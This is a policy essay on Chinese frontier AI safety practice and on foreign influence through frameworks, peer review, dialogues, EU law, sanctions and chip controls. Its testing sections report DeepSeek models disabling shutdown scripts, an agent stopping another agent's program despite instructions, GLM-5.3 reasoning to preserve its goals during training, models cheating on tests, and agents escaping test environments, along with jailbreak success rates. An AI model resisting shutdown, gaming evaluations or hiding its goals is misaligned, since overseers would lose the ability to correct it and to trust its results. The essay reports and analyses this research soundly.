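Even the strongest closed models can sometimes be jailbroken. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public results from the American security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of at least one success, though OpenAI could notice and close the account long before then.

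### Would they let people switch them off?

DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of Concordia AI's tests without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI also found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period. A model like that may resist being stopped but can't do much to succeed, so the same tendency would be more serious in a more capable successor.

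Another Chinese group had published a similar result a month earlier. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of agents using DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it disabled the software in 2% of tests.

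That drop is good evidence against the idea that the model is determined to survive, since such a model would presumably disregard the instruction more often. Fangcun's researchers instead attributed the behavior to the model's "drive to finish the job", which fits another incident in their tests. During a long task, V4.1 Flash stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

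A company using the model should add a sentence about shutdown to its standing instructions, but it has to think of each such case beforehand. Fangcun also tested through DeepSeek's public interface, so whatever protections DeepSeek ran there did not prevent the 39%. Concordia AI's 12% therefore may not apply to DeepSeek's hosted models in general. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, so even rare failures could affect many people.

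Both groups warn that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested, which Concordia AI saw frequently on its shutdown test. This could distort the results in either direction. A model might behave better because it expects to be checked, or it might disable a script because it has identified the scenario as artificial, with nothing real at stake. The percentages are therefore better for comparing two conditions of the same test than for predicting what an agent will do in an office.

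Apollo Research, a safety lab that looks for deception in AI models, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it inferred its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. If a model acts during training to keep its current goals, its developers may believe they have corrected a fault when they have only taught the model to hide it.

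Several testers have also caught Chinese models cheating. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being explicitly told not to. V4 Pro showed some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in Concordia AI's test environment. Concordia AI checked its logs for both cheating and refusals, because cheating can inflate a capability score and refusals can lower it.

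In September 2026 Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control by itself, though agents had done so in some incidents at American companies. MiniMax later reported that M4 had escaped from its test environment. These counts depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they are a poor basis for ranking countries.

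### Who tests whom?

Almost every tester has some interest in the result. Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to stay ahead and restricts the chips China can buy. CAICT is responsible to a ministry that promotes Chinese industry, and it needs companies to volunteer their models. Zhou Bowen co-authored Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report and heads TC260's AI safety working group.

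This makes the choice of test important, though it doesn't make any result wrong. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before evaluating V4 Pro, so it could not drop those on which the model did well. V4 Pro fell short of DeepSeek's own report on some tests, including a hacking benchmark. Outsiders can't inspect CAISI's private questions, and a critic in Beijing could reasonably object to that, but publishing them would defeat their purpose. Gray Swan also keeps its questions private.

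Funding is another problem for the small Chinese firms that do this work. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI. Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, but in November it worked with Tencent and another safety firm, Alice, to test Tencent's Hy4 model before release. Tencent competes with DeepSeek and is also one of its investors. A qualified Chinese tester with no connection to any developer would be hard to find. The paid and unpaid tests of DeepSeek models found shutdown resistance at nearly the same rate, which is somewhat reassuring, although the models and the tests were different.

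Chinese companies also have reasons to keep their own results private. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, attribute this secrecy to Beijing's caution about AI risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has explained that Chinese regulation does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

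Open weights partly make up for this. Anyone with suitable hardware can test a downloaded model without the developer's permission, remove its filters, and repeat another group's experiment on the same version. A closed model's owner can change it between tests or refuse access. Faults in GLM-5.3 and V4 Pro have therefore been published partly because these models are easy to examine. Doubao and the closed versions of Qwen may have just as many faults that outsiders haven't found.

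Testers don't always use this advantage. DeepSeek publishes V4 Pro's weights, but Concordia AI tested the model through a programming interface, so the 40% figure and the jailbreak results don't show how V4 Pro would behave after fine-tuning.

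## Which exchanges with outsiders have changed practice?

DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's assessment and published a policy on releasing weights, though no Chinese rule required it to do either. Contact with foreign researchers, companies and governments may help explain both decisions, but such influence is hard to prove. Chinese developers can read about models that write malware for themselves, and some would have worried about it without foreign contact.

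The best evidence that an exchange changed practice is a specific request followed by a specific change. A company's own account of where it got an idea is also useful, as is wording that probably came from a single source. The timing of a new policy soon after a conference is weak evidence, because there are so many conferences that this could easily be a coincidence.

### From Western frameworks to DeepSeek's policy

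Anthropic published the first of the current safety frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The format is now easy to copy. METR (2025), an American group that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly on what Western companies had published. The sample is in the public domain, so a Chinese company could fill in the blanks and publish the result without asking permission.

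Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI used the same basic design for their July 2025 framework and borrowed some of the measuring tools. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that one of the framework's red lines concerns making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The tests for that red line include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which American organisations developed. The yellow lines were more distinctive. SCSP connects them with the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph.

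That framework's influence on DeepSeek is the easiest to establish, because DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0, as ChinaTechNews reported. Other influences have to be inferred from wording. DeepSeek writes that these dangers are usually called "systemic risks" or "frontier risks" and uses "systemic risks" for both, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a news item in National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). American companies mostly write about frontier or catastrophic risk. "Systemic risk" is the legal term in the EU's AI Act, which ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. DeepSeek uses similar wording when it limits its policy to systemic risks from its models' "high-impact dual-use capabilities", as IT之家 reported in December 2026.

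DeepSeek's four risk areas also match the EU code's, except that the code adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. Someone at DeepSeek probably read the European text before the company settled on this list and vocabulary.

| Part of DeepSeek's policy | Closest earlier text | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Red-line categories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework | Strong, because DeepSeek refers to it |
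| The term "systemic risk" and the four risk areas | EU AI Act and code of practice | Good, because both the terms and the list match |
| Stricter conditions for more capable models | Western frameworks, the EU code and the Shanghai framework | Weak, because the idea is so common |
| AI science and technology ethics committee | Chinese ethics review rules | Strong, because the rules require such a committee |
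| Tiers set by comparison with the best open-weight model | No close match in the EU code or the Shanghai framework | Probably DeepSeek's own |

DeepSeek's most original work is in the last row. Under the EU code, a developer defines tiers by a model's measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has. DeepSeek instead compares its model with other developers' models. It also requires separate approval for the weights, a decision that companies with only hosted models don't have to make.

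Concordia AI probably helped introduce DeepSeek to the European ideas. It co-wrote the framework that DeepSeek refers to, and it called its November report on DeepSeek's model a "systemic risk assessment". It was also one of 20 organisations that the European AI Office chose in 2026 for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. Its staff therefore know what European regulators want to see, and can explain it to DeepSeek's engineers in Chinese.

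A less flattering explanation is that DeepSeek has European users and could face penalties under European law. Copying a regulator's vocabulary is an easy way to prepare for its questions. Both explanations could be true, since a company that needs to satisfy European regulators still has to learn how from someone.

Experience with the Seoul commitments suggests that a local adviser matters more than a signature. Z.ai signed in Seoul in 2024 but had published no framework two years later, while DeepSeek has published one without ever signing. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt that a pledge is the main thing to get from a Chinese lab.

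Western companies may also influence Chinese ones by setting an example. ByteDance gave its new safety department the English name "Model-Alignment & Preparedness", and OpenAI has had a Preparedness team since 2023. 刘 presented DeepSeek's policy as part of a wider trend, alongside OpenAI's announcement in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic had also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. These announcements make it easier for a safety manager in China to argue that serious companies accept delays, though they came too late to have inspired DeepSeek's 12-page policy, which was published on 3 December.

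### What *Nature*'s reviewers obtained

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and then submitted a paper about the model to *Nature*, where eight experts reviewed it. According to an editorial in the journal, the reviewers pointed out that the paper lacked information about safety tests. For example, it gave no estimate of how easily someone could build an unsafe model on top of R1. DeepSeek responded by adding a section on how it had evaluated R1's safety and how the model compared with its rivals. *Nature* published the paper that September, with DeepSeek's first published safety evaluation in it.

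DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much better with the filters used on DeepSeek's own service. It also acknowledged that fine-tuning could weaken the protections in an open-weight model. The difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model is now central to DeepSeek's release policy. DeepSeek had published results for both conditions more than a year before the policy, though it might have drawn the distinction anyway.

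The *Nature* review of DeepSeek's paper is the clearest case of an exchange with outsiders changing what a Chinese developer did. The reviewers made a specific request, and DeepSeek met it. They had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to publish in *Nature* and the editors could have rejected the paper. The two sides did not need to agree about the future of AI or relations between China and America.

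Peer review can't do much about the model itself, though. People had downloaded the weights long before the safety results appeared. AI companies also often replace a model before reviewers can finish assessing it. And editors have no leverage over a company that is happy to just post its paper online.

The experience did not make DeepSeek open in general, either. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which covers its disclosures as of December 2025, gives the company zero for explaining how it acquires its training data. DeepSeek had said that it trained R1's base model only on web pages and e-books, and elsewhere that it licenses some data from other companies, but this was too vague to earn a point. The model cards that DeepSeek has promised for future releases are a better test of whether disclosure has become a habit, since no editor will insist on them.

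### Scientists' meetings and official documents

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists meet privately and then publish a joint statement. These are Track 2 dialogues, unofficial talks between people with no authority to negotiate for their governments. Participants have included the Canadian deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The group met in England in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in 2025.

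At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their own red lines 16 months later, covering many of the same dangers. The scientists' statement may well have influenced them, but the shared term is weak evidence of this because "red line" is a standard phrase in Chinese politics, used for things like protected farmland.

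The call for "emergency preparedness" has a more interesting history. In September 2024 an international group of experts, including Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, urged governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies. Zhang and colleagues list what the Chinese authorities did next:

- In December 2024, TC260 issued draft guidelines on emergency response for generative AI services.
- In February 2025, a new national emergency plan put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases.
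- In April 2025, President Xi called for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.
- In September 2025, TC260 issued the final guidelines.

The scientists' statement may not have led to TC260's draft. TC260 published the draft only three months later, so its staff had probably started work before the statement. The content is also mostly Chinese in origin. TC260 took its ten categories of incident from a 2023 national standard, and its four phases, from prevention to recovery, match those that Chinese law already uses for floods and epidemics. The experts may have asked for emergency preparedness partly because they knew officials would recognise the idea. That's a sensible way to influence a government, but it makes it nearly impossible to tell who influenced whom.

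The guidelines recommend that providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and prepare for incidents such as tampering, hidden backdoors and AI-generated cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to go further and require developers to test for catastrophic risks and keep a safety framework. Chinese regulators have not required either. The paper, published in June 2026, is itself a product of exchange, with authors at Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan as well as Oxford and Williams College in Massachusetts.

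Chinese experts also helped with the International AI Safety Report, a review, chaired by Bengio, of the scientific evidence. For the first full edition, in January 2025, Yi Zeng sat on the panel of experts nominated by governments, and Yao was a senior adviser. The report makes no policy recommendations. In China, it is probably most useful as a source that officials can cite without seeming to repeat an American company's opinion.

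Published research may deserve some of the credit that people give to meetings. TC260's Framework 3.0 describes models that interfered with shutdown scripts or deliberately underperformed during tests. Foreign labs and research groups produced much of the early evidence for this behaviour and posted it online, where someone drafting a standard in Beijing could read it without attending a dialogue in Venice.

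Conferences are better at showing companies documents they can use. On 19 July 2026, more than 20 experts and officials met in Shanghai for a forum on frontier AI and agents, with people from UN bodies, leading Chinese and foreign AI companies and international think tanks. Organisers presented five pieces of work, including technical tools, grading standards, emergency plans and a survey of the field, according to *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪). One session covered how to respond when an agent gets out of control.

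Two months later, TC260 included grading principles and a risk management framework for agents in the appendices to Framework 3.0. Two months is very little time to write and approve such appendices, so it is more likely that some of the same people, or at least the same institutions, were working on both. For instance, Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and leads TC260's working group on AI safety.

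### How foreign contacts produced CnAISDA

Of all the developments in this field, the founding of CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's AI safety institute, owes the most to foreign contacts. Singer and colleagues traced its history through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. In the late 2010s, only a small group of Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Their concern became more respectable in China in 2023 because Chinese figures signed an American nonprofit's statement on the risk of extinction from AI and others attended the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

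Britain and America then set up AI safety institutes, so China needed a counterpart to talk to them. A group with good connections both abroad and in the Chinese government launched one, CnAISDA, in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. Besides Yao, the group included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

There is a strong case that the network would not exist in this form without the foreign institutes. But the contacts created an organisation for talking to foreigners, which Singer and colleagues think the government supported mostly because it wanted a voice in global discussions. As of mid-2025, CnAISDA had not turned its foreign contacts into domestic policies such as rigorous testing of Chinese models.

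It has had some role at home, convening the July 2025 session in Shanghai where the AIIA updated its safety commitments. Zhang and colleagues count five companies that signed the new version but not the first. If they are right, there was a second round of signatures after all, and DeepSeek's absence from it is a little more meaningful.

### Expertise or empty statements?

People who favour these contacts argue that they work slowly and mostly through individuals. A scientist who learns in Bletchley or Venice how foreigners test for deception becomes the obvious person to consult when a ministry needs to write about it. Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as evidence that ideas about safety can spread between very different political systems without a treaty. They also think a 2025 speech by Xi might reflect the group's influence.

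The official texts have changed in the direction we would expect if this argument is right. In 2025, TC260 added preventing loss of control to its governing principles. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" and connected it with humanity's long-term survival in a commentary on the website of the CAC, China's internet regulator. That argument would have been surprising on the CAC's website five years earlier.

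Sceptics reply that products have changed much less than texts. Channing Lee writes in SCSP's essay that people working on frontier risk in China appear to have far less institutional power than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The foreign-educated professor contributes a paragraph to the framework, while the CAC decides whether a chatbot can launch and the industry ministry counts how many businesses have adopted AI. Before the Paris summit, Singer saw an opportunity for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures there, but China launched a network instead.

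Until the summer of 2026, the sceptics were mostly right. Chinese companies had published almost no safety results with their models, and no known release had changed because of a dialogue. The best counterexample since then is DeepSeek's policy, which uses ideas from abroad and gives a committee the power to stop a release. If DeepSeek withholds a model's weights because of a red-line analysis, foreign ideas will have affected a product. That would still come about three years after Anthropic's first framework, and two Chinese institutions would have taken the most important step.

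This also suggests that judging a meeting by its immediate results can understate its value. A dialogue that produces only a vague statement may introduce the people who write a useful framework two years later. But organisers can use the same reasoning to defend conferences that achieve nothing. A funder could reasonably ask them which participants went on to write a standard or run a test, and whether those participants used anything they had learned at the meeting.

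### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was valuable but did not affect how companies train or release language models.

Talks under President Trump began in May 2026. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. The two governments also agreed to create a channel for telling each other about "SI incidents".

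Trump and Xi did not agree to slow AI development at the summit. Beforehand, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Afterwards he said he still intended to outpace China. ByteDance announced its safety department in October and DeepSeek its policy in December, but only the timing connects either announcement to the summit, and ByteDance would have needed to plan its reorganisation before Xi arrived.

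The incident channel is the more practical of the two agreements. To use it, the governments need to decide what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. Existing rules offer several models. Zhang and colleagues report that the EU code gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. TC260's guidelines already sort incidents into four levels of severity. Officials could start by agreeing to call their counterparts about any incident at their own country's most severe level.

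### Why misuse is easier to discuss than loss of control

During his visit to Washington, Xi called for China and the United States to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The AIIA's commitments, as updated in 2025, also mention the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse. Misuse by third parties, such as criminals or terrorists, is easier for the two governments to discuss because neither has to accuse the other or itself.

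If a gang downloaded an open-weight model, trained away its refusals and attacked hospitals in both Ohio and Hubei, both governments would be victims. The remedies are also fairly uncontroversial. Developers can test for hacking skills before release, strengthen refusals and leave the most dangerous material out of the training data. These measures cost money and may delay a release by some weeks, but they don't require either country to give up its competitive position in AI.

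Loss of control is harder to address because the danger comes from the developer's own system. The obvious remedies include slower development, limits on companies' internal use of their models, and outside inspections. Each government has reason to fear that it would comply while its rival cheated. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated approach to slowing down, and each side suspected that the other would gain. China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

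Evidence that models might resist control is also easier to dispute. Most experts will understand why it matters if a model helps an untrained volunteer plan a difficult laboratory procedure, but they may disagree about whether a model that disables a shutdown script in a test it recognised as a test would ever do so in real use.

The largest difficulty with cooperating against misuse by "third parties", though, is that both governments have agencies that hack foreign networks themselves. Those agencies may want the abilities that a joint test is meant to find, and neither government will be keen to show the other its best methods. Biology is a better subject for cooperation, provided that the experts compare harmless practice tasks and don't discuss recipes for pathogens.

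The two sides may also mean different things by misuse. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, began his list of AI risks with hostile forces using faked recordings and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare". If an American diplomat signs a general promise to stop the abuse of AI, Chinese officials could take it to cover political speech. The promise would need to name biological weapons or attacks on hospitals to be of much use.

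There is also some common ground on loss of control. Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control, and no government wants to lose control of its own systems. Lee asks whose control Xi meant. The incident channel avoids that question because it requires no agreement about who should govern AI or how fast anyone should develop it. If an agent escaped from a test in Shanghai and began attacking computers in Texas, a quick call could persuade American officials that it was an accident. But the lab would first have to tell the Chinese government. China's four-hour reporting rule applies only once there is damage, which may be too late to prevent the misunderstanding.

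## Do market rules, sanctions and public criticism change what companies do?

Talks and joint research only reach people who agree to take part. Outsiders can also pressure companies by setting conditions for entering a market, cutting off access to technology or investors, or publicising a product's faults. Such pressure has worked best on things a company could change easily, such as a privacy notice or an ethnic label in face-recognition software. There is much less evidence that it has improved work on frontier risk.

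### What Europe asks of Chinese developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. These extra duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

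EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A Chinese lab that is short of chips may therefore train a quite capable model that stays below this threshold, though the European Commission can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, and xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the list, but neither was Meta, so Chinese companies are not the only ones that haven't signed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

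Outsiders can't easily tell whether any Chinese developer complies. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes what the office expected companies to have ready, including their documentation and a representative in Europe, but does not name the companies that received the requests.

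Chinese model developers also stayed out of a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, which has about 190 signatories. Lenovo signed, but as a company that uses AI systems, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Technical difficulty probably isn't why the developers stayed out, since Chinese law already requires them to put visible and hidden labels on such content.

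The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alibaba, which has annual revenue of around $140 billion, the maximum fine would be more than $4 billion. DeepSeek probably earns too little for the percentage to matter, so its maximum would be €15 million, about a thousandth of what it raised in October.

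An order to withdraw a model would worry DeepSeek more than a fine would, though it would not affect copies already downloaded. The EU AI Office is also understaffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Did EU law produce DeepSeek's risk policy?

DeepSeek appears to have borrowed European terms, but this does not show that it wrote the policy to comply with European law. 刘 discusses the policy alongside recent moves by American companies and does not mention the EU.

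European pressure may explain why DeepSeek published its policy. It did so about 14 weeks after the AI Office sent out its questions, and put the policy in the "transparency centre" of its website. But nobody has reported that DeepSeek received those questions, and Chinese regulators and testers were also paying attention to frontier risk that autumn.

The content fits less well. The Commission's description of systemic risks also includes "threats to fundamental rights", according to *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026), a July news report. DeepSeek left out these threats, along with radiological and nuclear dangers. A lawyer preparing a file for the Commission would probably have included them, if only to explain why they did not apply.

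The European code also asks companies to divide responsibility for risk into four jobs: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the people who do these jobs must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. DeepSeek covers some of this by having an ethics committee and keeping its evaluators separate from its release managers, but the published accounts of its policy mention no budget.

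European law may have given DeepSeek some motive, but signing the code or giving the AI Office a full safety framework would be much stronger evidence that the company was responding to the law.

### What followed the bans on DeepSeek's app

Regulators have had clearer results with DeepSeek's app. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek at first replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the reply completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores.

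Italy's competition authority later had more success with a narrower complaint. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings.

South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025. DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. The regulator then found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a ByteDance subsidiary. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts there, revised its privacy policy and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. The app returned to Korean app stores in April.

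The regulator named the faults, DeepSeek corrected them within about two months, and it then regained access. This is good evidence that a market rule changed a Chinese AI company's practice.

Banning an app from government devices is less likely to produce such a change. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists several governments that kept DeepSeek's app off official devices in early 2025, including Taiwan and Australia, and notes that NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it. One of these governments' concerns was that a Chinese company must obey the Chinese state, and DeepSeek cannot change that with a new privacy policy. The bans may have protected official data, but there was little the company could do in response.

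The bans also did not stop people from using DeepSeek's models. Worldwide downloads surged during 2025 despite the models' security weaknesses, according to a CAISI analysis described in *DeepSeek has seen global surge despite model risks, US CAISI analysis says* (Whitford, 2025). Someone who runs the weights on their own computer does not send DeepSeek any data, so a privacy ban on the app does not cover them. The Italian and Korean cases concerned privacy and consumer information, and neither regulator asked DeepSeek to test whether its model could help with a cyberattack.

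### Surveillance of Uyghurs

The longest record of foreign pressure on Chinese AI companies comes from face recognition. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that Chinese police were using the technology to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region. That October the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations, including Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii, on its Entity List for their part in the repression there. American suppliers have since needed a licence to sell them controlled technology.

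In December 2020 IPVM, an American research firm that covers video surveillance, found further evidence in a 2018 report on Huawei's website. The report described a joint test with Megvii of whether their system could trigger a "Uyghur alarm" when it recognised a Uyghur person. The same month, IPVM and the New York Times reported that Alibaba's cloud website showed clients how to detect Uyghur faces in pictures and videos.

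| Company | What came to light | Its answer | What visibly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Marketing for a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese (2019) | It removed the page | Five subsidiaries ended contracts in Xinjiang (2024) |
| SenseTime | A joint venture with a security company in Xinjiang | It rejected later American accusations as unfounded | It sold its stake in April 2019 and set up an ethics council in January 2020 |
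| Megvii | The Uyghur alarm test with Huawei | It said its systems were not designed to target ethnic groups | No confirmed change to the product |
| Huawei | The same test | It said this was only a test, with no real-world use | It removed the report |
| Alibaba | Software that tagged Uyghur faces | It first said the feature was only for testing, then that it was "dismayed" | It said it had removed ethnic tags from its products |

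Alibaba gave the most satisfactory answer. It acknowledged that its cloud division had built the feature, said no customer had used it and promised not to let its technology identify ethnic groups. Alibaba had a lot to lose, since its shares traded in New York and it wanted foreign cloud customers. But removing a tag from a catalogue is easy, and outsiders could not check what remained in systems Alibaba had built for particular clients.

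Huawei changed its website without changing its position. The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with the company two days after the report, but losing his endorsement does not stop police forces from buying cameras.

SenseTime sold its stake six months before the Entity List decision, so the listing did not cause the sale, though press coverage may have. The sale and the new ethics council did not satisfy the US government. In December 2021 the US Treasury accused a SenseTime subsidiary of developing software that could identify Uyghurs, and barred Americans from investing in the group.

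Hikvision provides the best evidence that sanctions change what companies do. In March 2023 the US Commerce Department added five of its subsidiaries to the Entity List for their work in Xinjiang. In late 2024 Hikvision disclosed that the five had ended their contracts with local governments there. The subsidiaries gave up actual customers, and the US decision had targeted them specifically. But this came about five years after Hikvision was first listed, and the company may also have had commercial reasons to leave. Another supplier could also take over the cameras.

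Police demand is the main reason to doubt that surveillance itself changed much. In 2021 IPVM found Chinese police standards that called for systems to record people's ethnicity or skin colour. Hikvision and another camera maker had helped write them. As long as the police want that function, foreign pressure can persuade one company to stop advertising it without reducing how often the police use it.

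### Do chip controls leave less for safety?

American export controls were meant to slow Chinese AI, especially its military uses. People disagree about whether, as a side effect, they help or hinder safety work.

Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power. The complaint is partly plausible, because safety tests use chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

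A chip shortage explains why managers are tempted to cut safety testing, but they still choose which work to cut. Suppose a lab uses 100 of its 10,000 chips, or 1%, for safety testing. If export controls halve its supply, it can keep 100 chips on testing by raising that share to 2%. Other work then gets 4,900 chips instead of the 4,950 it would have had under the old split, a loss of about 1%.

Supporters say the controls give others more time to prepare. Graylin found that people in the industry put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Congressional projections suggest that China will not make an equivalent of Nvidia's H200 until 2028. If the controls delay a dangerous Chinese model by six months, hospitals and software companies have six more months to fix their systems. The delay helps only if they use it, so the argument is stronger for cyberattacks than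 for loss of control, for which no one has a ready fix.

Companies can also get around the controls. Graylin reports that Chinese labs still train frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips, which they access through partners outside China. He thinks the controls do burden companies, but that tightening them further would achieve less because companies have adapted to the shortage. His critics could reply that having to work around the controls still delays companies.

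Spending figures would help to settle the dispute, but no leading Chinese lab publishes how much money or computing power it devotes to safety. The available evidence is indirect:

- ByteDance has not put a figure on the computing capacity it promised its new safety researchers.
- Alibaba runs one of China's largest clouds, yet the Future of Life Institute gave it the same F for risk assessment as DeepSeek and Z.ai.
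- xAI has enormous data centres in the United States and got only a D- in that area.
- Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller than Alibaba, and both delayed the release of weights in 2026 to do more safety work.

The index grades partly measure disclosure, so Alibaba may do more than its F implies, but these cases suggest that having more chips is not enough to make a company careful. An American example suggests the same. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, and Fortune later reported that the team never got it.

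Whatever their effect on capabilities, the controls also give Chinese labs no reason to spend their remaining chips on safety, because a lab cannot get more chips by testing its models better. Selling chips without conditions would not give labs a reason either.

### What followed the cyber tests of 2026?

Foreign researchers published several critical reports on Chinese models in 2026, and Chinese companies then announced new safeguards. But the Chinese government was acting in the same months.

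| 2026 | Foreign tests and criticism | Chinese government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | British and American testers find that Kimi K3's safeguards don't stop it from attempting cyberattacks; low grades in the AI Safety Index | Xi warns of losing control of AI; Reuters reports that officials have met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai | Moonshot releases Kimi K3's weights on schedule |
| August | | | Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks |
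| September | Anthropic reports that simple techniques get past GLM-5.3's safeguards | TC260 publishes Framework 3.0 | |
| October | Irregular finds that GLM-5.3 refuses none of its offensive tasks | New AI export controls are in place | ByteDance announces its safety department |
| November | | | Concordia AI publishes the assessment that DeepSeek paid for |
| December | | | DeepSeek publishes its policy; MiniMax holds back M4's weights; reports of new restrictions at Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent |

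Z.ai's delay came a few weeks after the Kimi K3 tests, and its staff almost certainly knew about the criticism of a rival. But Z.ai said the reason was that GLM-5.3 had turned out better at finding security flaws than planned. Z.ai had also taken part in the Commerce Ministry's meetings. Any of these could have led to the delay, but Z.ai's own test results are the simplest explanation.

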